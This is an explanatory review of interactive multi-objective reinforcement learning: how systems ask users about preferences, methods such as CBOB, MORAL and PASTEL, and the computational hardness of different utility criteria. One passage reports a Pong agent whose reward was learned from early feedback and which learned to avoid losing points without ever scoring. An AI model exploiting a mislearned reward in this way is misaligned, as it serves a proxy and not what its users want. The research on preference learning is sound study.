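Noise also affects which questions are worth asking. Suppose the robot had a fifth policy worth (8.1, 6.9). This policy ties with B when the weight on speed is 0.5, and A ties with D at the same weight, so both comparisons cut the range of weights exactly in half. But an owner with a weight of 0.9 would find A better than D by 7.2 and the fifth policy better than B by only 0.08. With σ = 1, the owner would almost always compare A and D correctly, but would do little better than chance when comparing the fifth policy with B.

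One criterion for choosing questions is information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. A question the user can only guess at has almost no information gain, however evenly it divides the weights. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) cites 2020 work by Bıyık and colleagues in which this criterion led to faster learning and easier questions than trying to rule out as many weights as possible.

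Policies are also hard to compare if the user sees them only as long lists of states and actions. Shao and colleagues show that a policy can be represented instead by a few example runs, at most one more than the number of objectives. Each run has a probability, and the average of the runs' values, weighted by these probabilities, exactly equals the policy's value vector. A traveller could then compare a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise with a train that always takes an hour. Quadt and colleagues limit their tests to five objectives, because earlier research suggests that people can't validly compare options with more.

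Showing several options at once provides more information but takes more effort. Ranking four options, for example, gives six pairwise comparisons. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested six ways of giving feedback on text summaries or photo colours with 360 people. Participants spent less time per item when they compared two results than when they rated one, and more time per round when they judged longer lists. The researchers recommend lists in which users rank the options and show how far apart they are. Some of the interfaces used different optimisation algorithms, so the form of the questions may not explain all the differences.

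*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Expert users compared whole groups of behaviours in one interface and pairs in the other. In seven of ten sessions, the group interface produced better policies in the same amount of time, with an average reward of 1,043 compared with 648, but the experts rated the pairwise interface as easier to use.

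Even well-chosen questions reveal only preferences about the objectives that the system already scores. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (2025) reports a user study of a method that rearranges the elements of a mixed-reality display. In the first task, participants could arrange the display however they liked, and might have been following preferences that the method couldn't represent. The researchers therefore added a second task and explained the objectives to participants before it.

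Many researchers avoid such difficulties by simulating the user. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a system that lets people explore trade-offs through a language model. It compares the system with established interactive methods by having an AI agent play the decision maker. Simulation makes experiments easy to repeat, but can't show whether people would find the questions clear or tiring.

### Soft and hard bounds

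Some users can say more about what they want than a comparison allows. Doctors treating cervical cancer with brachytherapy, which places a radiation source inside the body, might aim for a dose that covers more than 95% of the tumour and refuse to go below 90%. Chen and colleagues call 95% the soft bound and 90% the hard bound. In their method, the user sets both bounds for each objective, looks at a few options, and moves one bound in response.

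The system treats the bounds as imprecise statements and updates its probabilities for them after each change. It also infers preferences from each change, assuming that the options closest to the new bound interest the user most. Separately, it checks for options that would become available if the user relaxed a hard bound slightly. This addresses the risk that an interactive search will settle in one region and miss something better elsewhere.

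Chen and colleagues tested the method with 21 online participants, who chose AI-generated magazine covers by balancing realism against vivid colours. By the second round, participants had found better options with bounds than with pairwise comparisons or full rankings, although the advantage was barely statistically significant. They rated bounds as more expressive than pairwise comparisons (4.25 versus 3.20 out of 5), but also more mentally demanding (3.75 versus 2.75).

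The extra check seemed to make participants more confident. The researchers measured confidence as the round in which a good option first appeared divided by the total number of rounds. This ratio averaged 0.80 with the check and 0.62 without it. It is high when people stop soon after seeing a good option, but it also rises if the good option takes longer to appear. Participants' ratings of their trust in each method are better evidence, and these were highest for the full method.

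In a further test, an expert planned brachytherapy for three past patients, with six objectives and 30 minutes for each plan. On a scale where the clinically approved plan scores 1, the expert averaged 1.11 by setting bounds and 0.80 by making pairwise comparisons. For one patient, the plan made with bounds covered 96.0% of the tumour with a bladder dose of 436 centigrays, while the best plan from pairwise comparisons covered 89.0% with a dose of 556. The difference is large, but it comes from a single expert who already knew which values were good. A robot owner who has never thought about energy scores may not be able to set useful bounds, and might find it easier to choose between two deliveries.

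## How are questions asked during reinforcement learning, and what have experiments found?

The corner method can always ask about good solutions, because an exact solver produces them on request. A reinforcement learner can only show the user what it has learned so far, which is usually poor early in training, so it has to decide when to ask as well as what to ask.

### Asking only when a calculation gets stuck

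Timing is easiest to handle in planning, where the system already knows how its environment works. Value iteration is a standard way to compute the best policy in that case. It works out the value of each state with one step left, uses the results for two steps, and so on:

vₜ(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) vₜ₋₁(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Finding the maximum requires numerical rewards, which many users can't supply. In 2013, Weng and Zanuttini proposed interactive value iteration for users who can only rank the possible rewards.

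Suppose the delivery robot's owner can rate a delivery as bad, fair or good. The system can set the reward for a bad delivery to 0 and for a good one to 1, so the only unknown is the reward x for a fair delivery. For each action, the system keeps a value vector containing the expected number of deliveries of each kind, and the rewards 0, x and 1 act as its weights.

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* describes how the system compares two such vectors, v and v′:

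1. It checks whether one is at least as good for any rewards in the right order. For example, one good and one fair delivery always beat two fair ones.
2. If not, it finds the lowest value that (v − v′)·r can take for any rewards r consistent with the answers so far. If this is zero or more, v is at least as good. The system also tries this the other way round.
3. If neither vector wins, it asks the user.

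For example, two fair deliveries are worth 2x, and one good and one bad delivery are together worth 1, so the system has to ask which pair the owner prefers. If the owner prefers the two fair ones, x is at least 0.5. The system can then work out, without asking again, that three fair deliveries are better than one good and two bad ones.

Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, but this can still be too many for a person. The later paper therefore makes three changes. The system first calculates the vectors for all the actions, so that if the third action beats the first two, it doesn't need to ask which of those two is better. It then starts with the questions whose answers are likely to settle others, which it can find, for example, by drawing many possible sets of rewards and picking the question that divides them most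 evenly. It also tolerates small errors in the early rounds and reduces the tolerance to zero later. The paper reports that these changes significantly reduced the number of questions.

The third change makes sense because early rounds look only a few steps ahead, and later rounds replace their results. A question asked too early may waste the user's time, but it doesn't mislead the system, because a correct answer about rewards stays correct however much the policy changes.

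### Learning about the rewards and the user together

In reinforcement learning, the system must also learn what its actions achieve. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, which has a single state and in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. In the multi-objective version, each arm gives a random reward vector. The delivery robot could treat A, B and D as arms and learn their average results by trying them.

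Thompson sampling is a popular method for ordinary bandits. The system keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest value. It rarely pulls an arm that has done badly many times, but may still pull one it has tried only a few times.

*Interactive Thompson Sampling for Multi-objective Multi-armed Bandits* (Roijers, Zintgraf and Nowé, 2017) extended the idea to a user with unknown preferences. The system learns about the arms and the user at the same time, so it is uncertain about both. Drawing twice from the distributions that describe this uncertainty gives a simple test of whether a question is worth asking. Suppose one draw gives a speed weight of 0.8, which favours A, and another gives 0.6, which favours B. Asking the owner to compare A and B could then change what the robot does.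 Once almost every draw falls between 0.3 and 0.75, the range that favours B, there is little left to ask.

Roijers and colleagues measured regret against always pulling the best arm. They found that the regret of their interactive methods was close to that of standard bandit methods that knew the user's true utility function. Starting without the preferences therefore added little regret, although the methods had to ask the user questions.

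In 2020, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues extended this approach to utility functions that aren't weighted sums. Both the regret and the number of questions grew far more slowly than the number of pulls.

The timing of questions matters even in bandit problems, which have only one state. *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has separate budgets for pulling arms and asking questions, and plans when to do each. It was significantly more likely to find the best arm than systems that asked at fixed intervals.

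However, bandits leave out the major difficulty of learning a behavior. The robot in a bandit problem can pull arm B in the first round, but a real robot may need millions of steps to learn to drive as well as B does.

### CBOB

Li and Guo designed their method, CBOB, for these harder tasks. It begins with a seeding stage that does not use the user's preferences. With two objectives, the system trains a separate network for each of six evenly spaced weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With three objectives, it uses 21 vectors. The networks learn by proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update.

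After seeding, the system repeats three steps:

1. Show the user two policies and ask which is better, or whether they are equally good.
2. Update a model of the user's utility function.
3. Shift the weights towards those of the policies that the model rates highly, and continue training.

The first few pairs are random. After that, the system picks the two policies with the highest predicted utility plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for policies whose predicted utility is more uncertain and for those that have appeared in fewer questions.

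The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts unknown values from known ones nearby and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. If the owner likes a policy worth (8, 7), the model predicts that they will also like one worth (7.9, 7.1), but its prediction for one worth (1, 10) is much less certain. The model allows for noisy answers and doesn't assume that utility is a weighted sum.

For the third step, the system keeps the best-rated 80% of the policies along with their weights. It fills the remaining 20% with copies of randomly chosen good policies, which it trains with new weights. To create these, it spreads weight vectors evenly and moves each one part of the way towards the nearest weight vector among the good policies:

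new w = w + η(w_near − w)

For example, if η = 0.5 and the nearest good policy has weights of (0.8, 0.2), weights of (0.4, 0.6) become (0.6, 0.4). Most of the training therefore moves towards the region the user likes, but some still explores the area around it.

### How CBOB compared with other methods

Li and Guo tested CBOB on seven tasks with simulated robots and on the design of a power system of several small grids. CBOB asked 40 questions in each run. Runs on the robot tasks lasted 8 million steps, with 400,000 for seeding. The simulated user cared about only one objective in each case. Trying each objective in turn gave 18 cases, with 10 runs each.

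On the robot tasks, they measured how far the best policy's score on the favoured objective fell short of 10,000. The table shows some of the average shortfalls converted back into scores. The PGMORL method is meant to cover the full Pareto front. The meta-learning method trains a general policy and then fine-tunes it for the user's weights.

| Task and favoured objective | CBOB | PGMORL | Envelope Q-learning | Meta-learning |
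|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, speed | 7,638 | 6,204 | 446 | 1,321 |
| Hopper, jumping height | 5,413 | 3,840 | 58 | 5,070 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 2,459 | 2,446 | 1,257 | 2,248 |
| Swimmer, energy | 150 | 150 | 150 | 140 |

Compared with three methods that ignore preferences, CBOB had the best result in 15 of 18 cases and tied for best in the other three. Compared with four methods that use preferences, it was best in 14 cases and tied for best in four. Some wins were tiny. On half-cheetah with speed favoured, another full-front method scored 2,458, one point less than CBOB.

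Envelope Q-learning's very low scores may reflect its poor fit with continuous control more than any disadvantage of training for every preference. Its update compares the possible next actions, which is easy in a game with a few buttons but much harder for a robot with continuous motor commands.

The choice of user also favoured CBOB. The seeding stage includes the weight vector (1, 0), which is exactly right for a user who cares only about the first objective, so the questions are only needed to find out which end of the front this user prefers. A designer who knew this preference could train on that objective alone from the start, but Li and Guo don't compare CBOB with an ordinary single-objective learner.

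They also report the average distance from the target over all the final policies, and CBOB does especially well on this measure. But the measure penalises a method for covering the front. Suppose the delivery robot's owner cares only about speed and the target is a speed of 10. A method that returns only A has an average distance of 0, while one that returns A, B and D has an average distance of 3.7, even though the owner would choose A in both cases.

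In a separate test, the user put a weight of about 70% on one objective and 30% on the other. CBOB generally found policies with a moderate bias, but on a task with a four-legged robot its policies favoured the less preferred objective too much. Li and Guo show these results only as plots.

The number of questions could often be lower. Asking 40 questions was not significantly better than asking 20. When the user favoured saving energy, even 10 were enough on half-cheetah, but 10 gave much worse results on a two-legged walking task.

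The type of preference model seems to have mattered more. When the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a method that inferred weights, the humanoid's speed score dropped from 7,638 to 764. This is surprising because the user's weights were simply (1, 0), so the cause may be that particular method rather than learning weights in general. A third model, which learned to rank policies, did slightly better than the Gaussian process in two of the 18 cases.

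Li and Guo interpret their results as evidence that asking during training is better than asking before or after it. However, the competing methods also use different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

### Questions that come too early

Li and Guo added the seeding stage because they found in preliminary experiments that asking questions from the beginning was ineffective. They suggest that policies far from the Pareto front mislead the user, but they give no figures from these experiments.

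This could happen because of the way CBOB uses answers. Suppose that the delivery robot's owner cares mostly about speed. Early in training, the network with a high weight on speed keeps crashing and is worth (1, 2), while the cautious network is worth (2, 4). The owner chooses the cautious one, since it is better on both objectives. CBOB then shifts training towards that network's weights, which emphasise energy. Although the owner compared the two policies correctly, the answer was a poor guide to which weights would eventually produce a fast robot.

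Interactive value iteration avoids this problem because it uses an answer only to rule out possible rewards. A method that rules out weights would also avoid a false conclusion here. But the cautious policy is better for every weighting, so the answer would rule out no weights and the question would be wasted.

Other researchers also wait before asking questions. Zeng first trains without them because untrained networks behave too noisily for answers to mean much. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PASTEL, a method whose policies are decision trees that people can read. PASTEL first trains an expert policy without preferences and uses it to generate the first trees. The user then compares pairs of trees, which may differ in size or fairness as well as performance, while an evolutionary algorithm creates new trees to suit the estimated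 preferences.

PASTEL also removes dominated trees before choosing a question, because comparing one with a clearly better tree reveals little about trade-offs. Removing them would have prevented the wasted question in the example. Milani and colleagues found that, in two environments with simulated answers, PASTEL matched preferences better than standard techniques and needed fewer questions.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tested timing more directly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system shows the user pairs of short video clips of its behaviour and learns an entire reward function from the answers, without a list of objectives. In one experiment with simulated answers, they compared the usual version, which asks questions throughout training, with one that asks them all at the start.

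The version that asked questions only early in training did poorly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips showed an agent that had barely learned to play, so the learned reward function was unreliable in situations that only a better player would reach. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback while the system is learning.

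This is stronger evidence about timing than the comparison between CBOB and its competitors, because the learning method stayed the same. It may apply less to systems that already score each objective, because they need only a few weights from the user, and those weights are the same for beginners and experts if utility is a weighted sum. The experiment doesn't show how good the results would be if the user answered only after training.

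### Searches that get stuck

An algorithm that waits for good policies can still narrow its search too far. In Li and Guo's preliminary experiments, CBOB tended to get trapped in local optima when it trained only with the weights of the best-rated policies, so it uses new weights for 20% of its policies.

Their later test of this feature supports it only weakly. On three robots with two possible favourites each, the version without new weights did just as well in four of the six cases, judged by its best policy. The only large difference was on the walking task when the user favoured speed:

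| Share of policies with new weights | Speed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,388 |
| 20% | 1,952 |
| 50% | 1,377 |
| 80% | 1,487 |

If exploration were the main reason for the improvement, we would expect some benefit at 50% too. The range of settings that help may be narrow, or the result at 20% may have been luck on this task.

Zeng's experiments show more clearly what a restricted search can gain and lose. The method is a modified version of PGMORL. In each round, the user picks a favourite from the current Pareto front, and the system then continues only with policies that reach a lower bound on every objective:

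bound = z − δ√|z|

Here z is the favourite's score on that objective, and δ determines how much worse a policy may be. With δ = 0.5, an owner who picks A, which scores (10, 1), sets bounds of 8.4 for speed and 0.5 for energy. B scores (8, 7), which is below the speed bound, so the system would no longer train from it, even if the owner would have preferred it. The owner can still go back to a policy outside the bounds, but only if the search has already found it.

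Zeng compared this method with the original PGMORL on two tasks. In one, a car has to get out of a valley, and the objectives are time and fuel. In the other, a simulated cheetah has to run fast without using much energy. For each task, Zeng set three targets and counted how many of five runs reached them within a fixed number of steps. The simulated user always picked the policy closest to the target.

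| Task | Target | Interactive method | PGMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Balanced | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Car | Mostly time | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Car | Mostly fuel | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cheetah | Balanced | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Cheetah | Mostly speed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheetah | Mostly energy | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

For the balanced car, PGMORL was slightly faster, averaging 2.0 million steps compared with 2.4 million. Each method was therefore better on three of the six targets.

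Zeng's explanation is that a wide search can reach a balanced policy from several directions. It might learn to drive fast first and then to save fuel, or the other way round. Tight bounds rule out such detours. They help more when the target is extreme, because training at the other end of the front is wasted. The fast cheetah is an exception, apparently because learning to run fast takes a lot of exploration.

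The simulated user probably made the problem worse. It often chose the same policy for many rounds without improvement, whereas a person might notice the lack of progress and try another. In one run, no policy satisfied the bounds, so the system had nothing left to train. Zeng suggests relaxing the bounds automatically when progress stops.

Zeng also compared the final policies with those that a simulated user chose from a finished PGMORL front. Neither approach was consistently better. On the cheetah task, choosing afterwards generally gave better policies for balanced preferences, while asking during training gave better ones for saving energy.

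### Learning the objectives from demonstrations

In most of these methods, a designer has already written a reward function for each objective. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that can learn some of these functions from demonstrations, inferring one from each expert's. It then trains one policy on a weighted sum of the rewards and uses comparison queries to learn the weights.

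MORAL begins by treating all non-negative weight vectors up to a certain length as equally likely. After each answer, it updates their probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy choices:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(w·rᵢ) / (exp(w·rᵢ) + exp(w·rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the total reward vectors of two runs. If run i is better by 1, the user chooses it 73% of the time, and if it is better by 3, the user chooses it 95% of the time. If totals were in the hundreds, a single answer could practically eliminate a large share of the weights, so MORAL rescales the learned rewards first.

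Training continues with the average of the remaining weights. Meanwhile, the system searches recent runs for the pair that would rule out the most weights whichever answer the user gave, and saves that pair for the next question.

Peschl and colleagues tried this in a small simulated building with six lost people and a fire. A designer's reward function covered fighting the fire, and the system learned about rescuing people from 50 simulated demonstrations. The simulated user always preferred the run in which more people were saved, and used time spent on the fire to break ties. The researchers spread 25 questions evenly through training and compared the results with those of Christiano and colleagues' method:

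| | MORAL | Christiano and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Score for fighting the fire | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Questions | 25 | 1,000 |
| Training steps | 3 million, plus 3 million to learn from demonstrations | 12 million |

After 10 questions, MORAL was already saving everyone, though it spent less time on the fire. MORAL started with one finished reward function and 50 demonstrations, so its questions only had to settle the balance between two objectives, while the other method had to learn from its answers what the objectives were. The comparison therefore doesn't show that MORAL learns 40 times as much from each answer.

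The second test had a larger grid with packages to deliver, people to help, dirty tiles to clean and vases to avoid. The simulated user wanted the first three in a given ratio, such as 3:1:1, and the researchers tried many ratios. With 25 questions, MORAL matched most of these ratios closely. More questions brought the policies closer to the requested ratio when MORAL chose them carefully, but with random questions, 50 gave worse results than 25.

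Peschl and colleagues also replaced some of the answers with random ones. The match became much worse when 10% of the answers were random, and deteriorated more slowly beyond that. Even with 30% random answers, carefully chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers.

In the final experiment, the simulated user preferred whichever run broke more vases. Both sets of demonstrations avoided vases, and the number of broken vases fell during training despite the user's answers. The weights can't be negative, so the user could only choose between two rewards that both discouraged breaking vases. This restriction protects against a malicious user, but it would also block a legitimate preference that none of the demonstrations reflected.

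Peschl and colleagues warn that MORAL can also settle on a local optimum, because its questions cover only runs from its current policy. They suggest using a separate exploration policy to find more varied runs.

### Waiting for a person to answer

In the experiments with CBOB, MORAL, PASTEL and Zeng's method, a program answered the questions in place of a human user. A program answers instantly, whereas a person would have to stay available throughout training. Zeng considered a human user impractical because the experiments would have required constant attention. Runs averaged from 11 minutes to almost an hour and a half, and each test needed several. With CBOB, a user would answer 40 questions, about one every 190,000 training steps after the seeding stage.

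Li and Guo assume that the user fully understands what the system shows, which they admit may be unrealistic, particularly with more than three objectives. They also assume that preferences stay the same throughout training, although a main argument for asking during training is that people learn what they want by seeing the options.

Some recent studies have used real people, but they don't answer these questions. The study of groupwise comparisons tested two interfaces, not when to ask questions. The tests with magazine covers, summaries and photos didn't involve a robot learning to act, so participants never had to judge the clumsy early behaviour that Li and Guo found misleading, or wait for the next policy to finish training.

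## Which search problems become tractable once preferences are known, and which stay hard?

Pausing a search to ask the user about their preferences makes sense only if the answer makes the rest of the search easier. If a problem is hard because it has so many possible trade-offs, knowing the user's preferences removes most of the difficulty. But some problems are hard even for one exactly stated preference. In those cases, asking early only reduces the number of hard problems the system has to solve.

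A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. "Fast" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so many instances of an NP-hard problem may still be easy.

### Weighted sums

If the delivery robot's owner gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), the system can replace each reward vector with one number and train as usual. For example, (3, 2) becomes 2.5. The system then needs only one deterministic policy instead of a possibly very large coverage set. Roijers and colleagues add that keeping the objectives separate during learning may still be worthwhile, because the value vector can be easier to estimate than the weighted sum.

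A robot that knows the weights still has to learn what its actions do. In Wu and colleagues' bounds, knowing the weights reduces the experience this takes by at most a factor of min(d, S). If only one long sequence of actions earns any reward, the robot has to find that sequence whatever the weights are.

Knowing the user's preferences helps most with spanning-tree problems. In the five-point network that Benabbou and Lust use as an example, one link costs (8, 1, 1) and another (2, 2, 2), and which has the lower cost depends on the user's weights. Once the weights give each link a single cost, Prim's algorithm starts at any point and repeatedly adds the lowest-cost link to a point it hasn't reached yet. This always produces a lowest-cost tree, so one short calculation replaces a search through a possibly exponential number of Pareto-optimal trees.

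Knowing the user's weights means the travelling salesman problem only has to be solved once, but solving it is as hard as before, because the problem is NP-hard even if each road has only one length. Always going to the nearest unvisited city doesn't reliably give the shortest route, because the route may end up far from the starting city.

In Benabbou and Lust's tests with six objectives and 100 points, their corner method took about 0.04 seconds per solve for spanning trees and 0.58 seconds for round trips. Pairing the current favourite with its strongest rival led to more questions and more solves, which added 32 seconds for the trees and 17 minutes for the round trips. Well-chosen questions therefore save more time when each solve is slow. Even so, finding the best of more than 10¹⁵⁵ possible round trips took only about half a second, so an NP-hard problem of moderate size can be manageable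 in practice.

### When utility isn't a weighted sum

Prim's algorithm works because the weighted cost of a tree is the sum of the weighted costs of its links. In the earlier example of the row of towns, each cable requires either only money or only time. A user might want the larger of the two totals to be as small as possible. This preference is exact, but it makes the right cable for one pair of towns depend on the choices for all the others. If the costs can be any whole numbers, the task is the NP-hard partition problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible.

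Benabbou and Lust's method also covers some non-linear utility functions. However, it assumes that an efficient algorithm exists for the problem once preferences are known, and nobody has found one for this user.

In a Markov decision process, results can also vary from run to run, so the designer has to decide what the utility function applies to. Let R be the total reward vector of one run. The two main criteria are:

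- Utility of expected returns, u(E[R]), which averages the results first and then calculates the utility.
- Expected utility of returns, E[u(R)], which calculates the utility of each run and then averages.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, and the average journey matters. If the employer fines the commuter for each late arrival, each journey matters separately. The two criteria are equivalent when preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives, but otherwise they can lead to different policies.

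Suppose that a delivery consists of a corridor, where the robot earns (1, 1), and a ramp, where it can drive in three ways. The owner's utility is speed × energy saving, which favours a balance between the two:

| On the ramp | Reward there | Total | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (8, 0) | (9, 1) | 9 |
| Moderate | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | 16 |
| Gentle | (0, 8) | (1, 9) | 9 |
| Toss a coin between fast and gentle | (8, 0) or (0, 8) | (5, 5) on average | 25 for the average, 9 for each delivery |

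An owner who cares about the average should have the robot toss a coin between fast and gentle driving, and one who cares about each delivery should have it drive moderately. No weighted sum would favour moderate driving, because it is worth 4 at any weights and the better of fast and gentle driving is always worth at least 5. The example is based on one in *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) that uses the logarithm of the product as its utility function.

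### Judging the average

With u(E[R]), the value of an action depends on what the policy does elsewhere. Suppose half of the deliveries take a flat route that earns (6, 10) for speed and energy. The rest take a hilly route, where the robot can earn either (8, 6) or (2, 8). The owner wants an average energy score of at least 8, and then as much speed as possible. If the robot considers the hilly route alone, only (2, 8) meets the requirement, which gives an average of (4, 9) over all deliveries. But (8, 6) would give an average of (7, 8), which is faster and still meets the energy requirement. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar failure, where a learner that chooses actions state by state misses the best policy.

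The system can avoid this by choosing all its action probabilities together. On the ramp, if it drives fast on a share p of deliveries and gently on the rest, the average total is (1 + 8p, 9 − 8p). The product of the two numbers rises from 9 at p = 0 to 25 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 9 at p = 1. The product has only one peak, so a search that keeps moving uphill will find it.

In a larger problem, the system chooses how often to take each action in each state. The average rewards are linear in these frequencies, so if the utility function is concave (further gains are worth less and less), every local optimum is still a global one. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) points out that there is an efficient way to compute the best stochastic policy for Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the objectives. The policy doesn't have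 to depend on past rewards either. According to a result cited in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026), stochastic policies that depend only on the current state and the time can achieve every Pareto-optimal value vector.

Learning from samples adds a complication because the system needs the slope of the utility function at the true average but has only an estimate of that average. If utility is logarithmic, the slope is 1 divided by the average. If the true average is 5 and the estimates are 4 and 6 equally often, the estimated slope averages 0.208 instead of 0.2. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to overcome this bias with little overhead. The number of samples needed for an error of ε then grows as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

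### Why the Bellman equation fails for single runs

Value iteration and Q-learning rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the next state. This lets the system work out the best action on the ramp without knowing how the robot got there. The same approach would work for E[u(R)] only if the utility of a delivery were the sum of the utilities of its parts. The corridor's (1, 1) has a utility of 1 and moderate driving's (3, 3) has a utility of 9, but the whole delivery's (4, 4) has a utility of 16 instead of 10.

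This can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose the robot sometimes hurries through the corridor and earns (2, 0) there:

| On the ramp | Utility of the ramp alone | Total utility after (1, 1) | Total utility after (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (8, 0) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Moderate (3, 3) | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Gentle (0, 8) | 0 | 9 | 16 |

A system that works backwards from the ramp would always choose moderate driving. This is right after (1, 1), but after (2, 0) the robot should drive gently. Hayes and colleagues express the problem as an inequality:

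max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)]

Here R⁻ is the reward so far and R⁺ the reward still to come.

Applying the utility function to each step's reward would allow utility to be added up across steps again. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends this when a combination of rewards matters at a particular moment, for example because it is dangerous. But this expresses a different preference from applying the function to the total reward. In an example by Roijers and colleagues, utility depends on how far the total falls short of (3, 3), and the system earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0). The total reaches the target, so its utility is 0. Calculated step by step, the utility is −3.03, because each step falls short on one objective.

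### Adding past rewards to the state

The system can make the Bellman equation valid again by including the accumulated reward in the state. Being on the ramp with (1, 1) and being there with (2, 0) are then different states, and each can have its own best action. Kim and colleagues also include the time, and give each step a reward equal to the increase in utility:

u(R⁻ + r) − u(R⁻)

In the example, the corridor earns 1 and moderate driving then earns 16 − 1 = 15, for the correct total of 16. An earlier method gave the whole reward at the end of the run. Spreading it over the steps gives the learner earlier feedback on which actions helped.

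The drawback is that the enlarged problem has many more states. Suppose the robot's building has 1,000 states, a delivery takes ten steps, and each step earns a whole number from 0 to 10 on each objective. Two objectives have 101² = 10,201 possible pairs of totals, so the enlarged problem has up to about 10 million states, even without counting the time. A third objective increases this to about a billion.

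If rewards can take any value, almost every history may have a different total. Kim and colleagues note that the enlarged state space is then generally continuous, which makes an exact solution impractical even when the original problem fits in a small table. They therefore optimise the policy from a sample of recorded runs.

### Hard even with everything known

A better algorithm can't remove this difficulty in general. Fan and colleagues proved that maximising the expected Nash welfare of each run is hard even to approximate, even when the environment has no randomness and the utility function is known. In their proof, a system receives items one at a time and gives each to one of several people, adding the item's value to that person's objective. A policy is then a way to divide indivisible items, and doing this to maximise Nash welfare is known to be hard. No fast algorithm can always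 get within a certain constant factor of the maximum unless fast algorithms exist for all NP-complete problems.

This problem would become tractable if policies were judged by their average over many runs, because the system could then choose at random. If two people value a single item at 1 each, tossing a coin gives them (0.5, 0.5) on average, although in each run one of them gets nothing. Fan and colleagues judged single runs because they didn't want to call such a policy fair.

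The proof allows any number of people, so it doesn't establish how hard the approximation is with two objectives. If two people agree on the value of every item, finding the best division is another partition problem. This is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate, because rounding the values reduces the number of possible totals.

In a related result, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard when the objective depends on how often the system visits each state during a single run. This holds even if the objective being minimised is smooth and convex, although convexity normally makes minimisation easier.

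Fan and colleagues developed a version of Q-learning that stores one vector of expected future rewards for each state and action, and adds the accumulated reward only when choosing an action. The method converges, and in two simulated environments it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum. But their hardness result implies that it can't always get close to the best policy quickly.

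### Deterministic policies

The efficient methods for averages depend on randomness, which isn't always acceptable. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) mentions that random behaviour is hard to reproduce, which makes debugging more difficult, and that all copies of a product should have the same design. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any deterministic policy without memory achieves a given value vector, even with two objectives.

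Their proof works like this for the delivery robot. Suppose it is sent along one of four routes, with probabilities 3/21, 5/21, 6/21 and 7/21. On each route, it must either always drive fast or always drive gently. The owner wants it to drive fast on exactly 10/21 of its deliveries, so the system has to find routes whose numerators add up to 10, here 3 and 7. Four routes give only 16 combinations, but 50 routes give more than 10¹⁵. If the robot may choose at random, the system doesn't need to search, because the robot can drive fast with probability 10/21 on every route.

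The owner's wishes are completely clear in this example, so asking about them earlier wouldn't help, but giving the policy some memory might. In one of Delgrange and colleagues' examples, a deterministic policy without memory can reach each of two goals with probability 0.7. A policy that acts differently the second time it visits a certain state reaches one goal with certainty and the other with probability 0.8. But the best deterministic policy may need an arbitrarily large memory.

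If policies can use both randomness and memory, checking whether a value vector is achievable takes polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. When the number of objectives can grow, even this version is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete.

Delgrange and colleagues nevertheless computed approximate Pareto fronts of deterministic policies for 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states and more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible policies. They expressed each problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and used a commercial solver.

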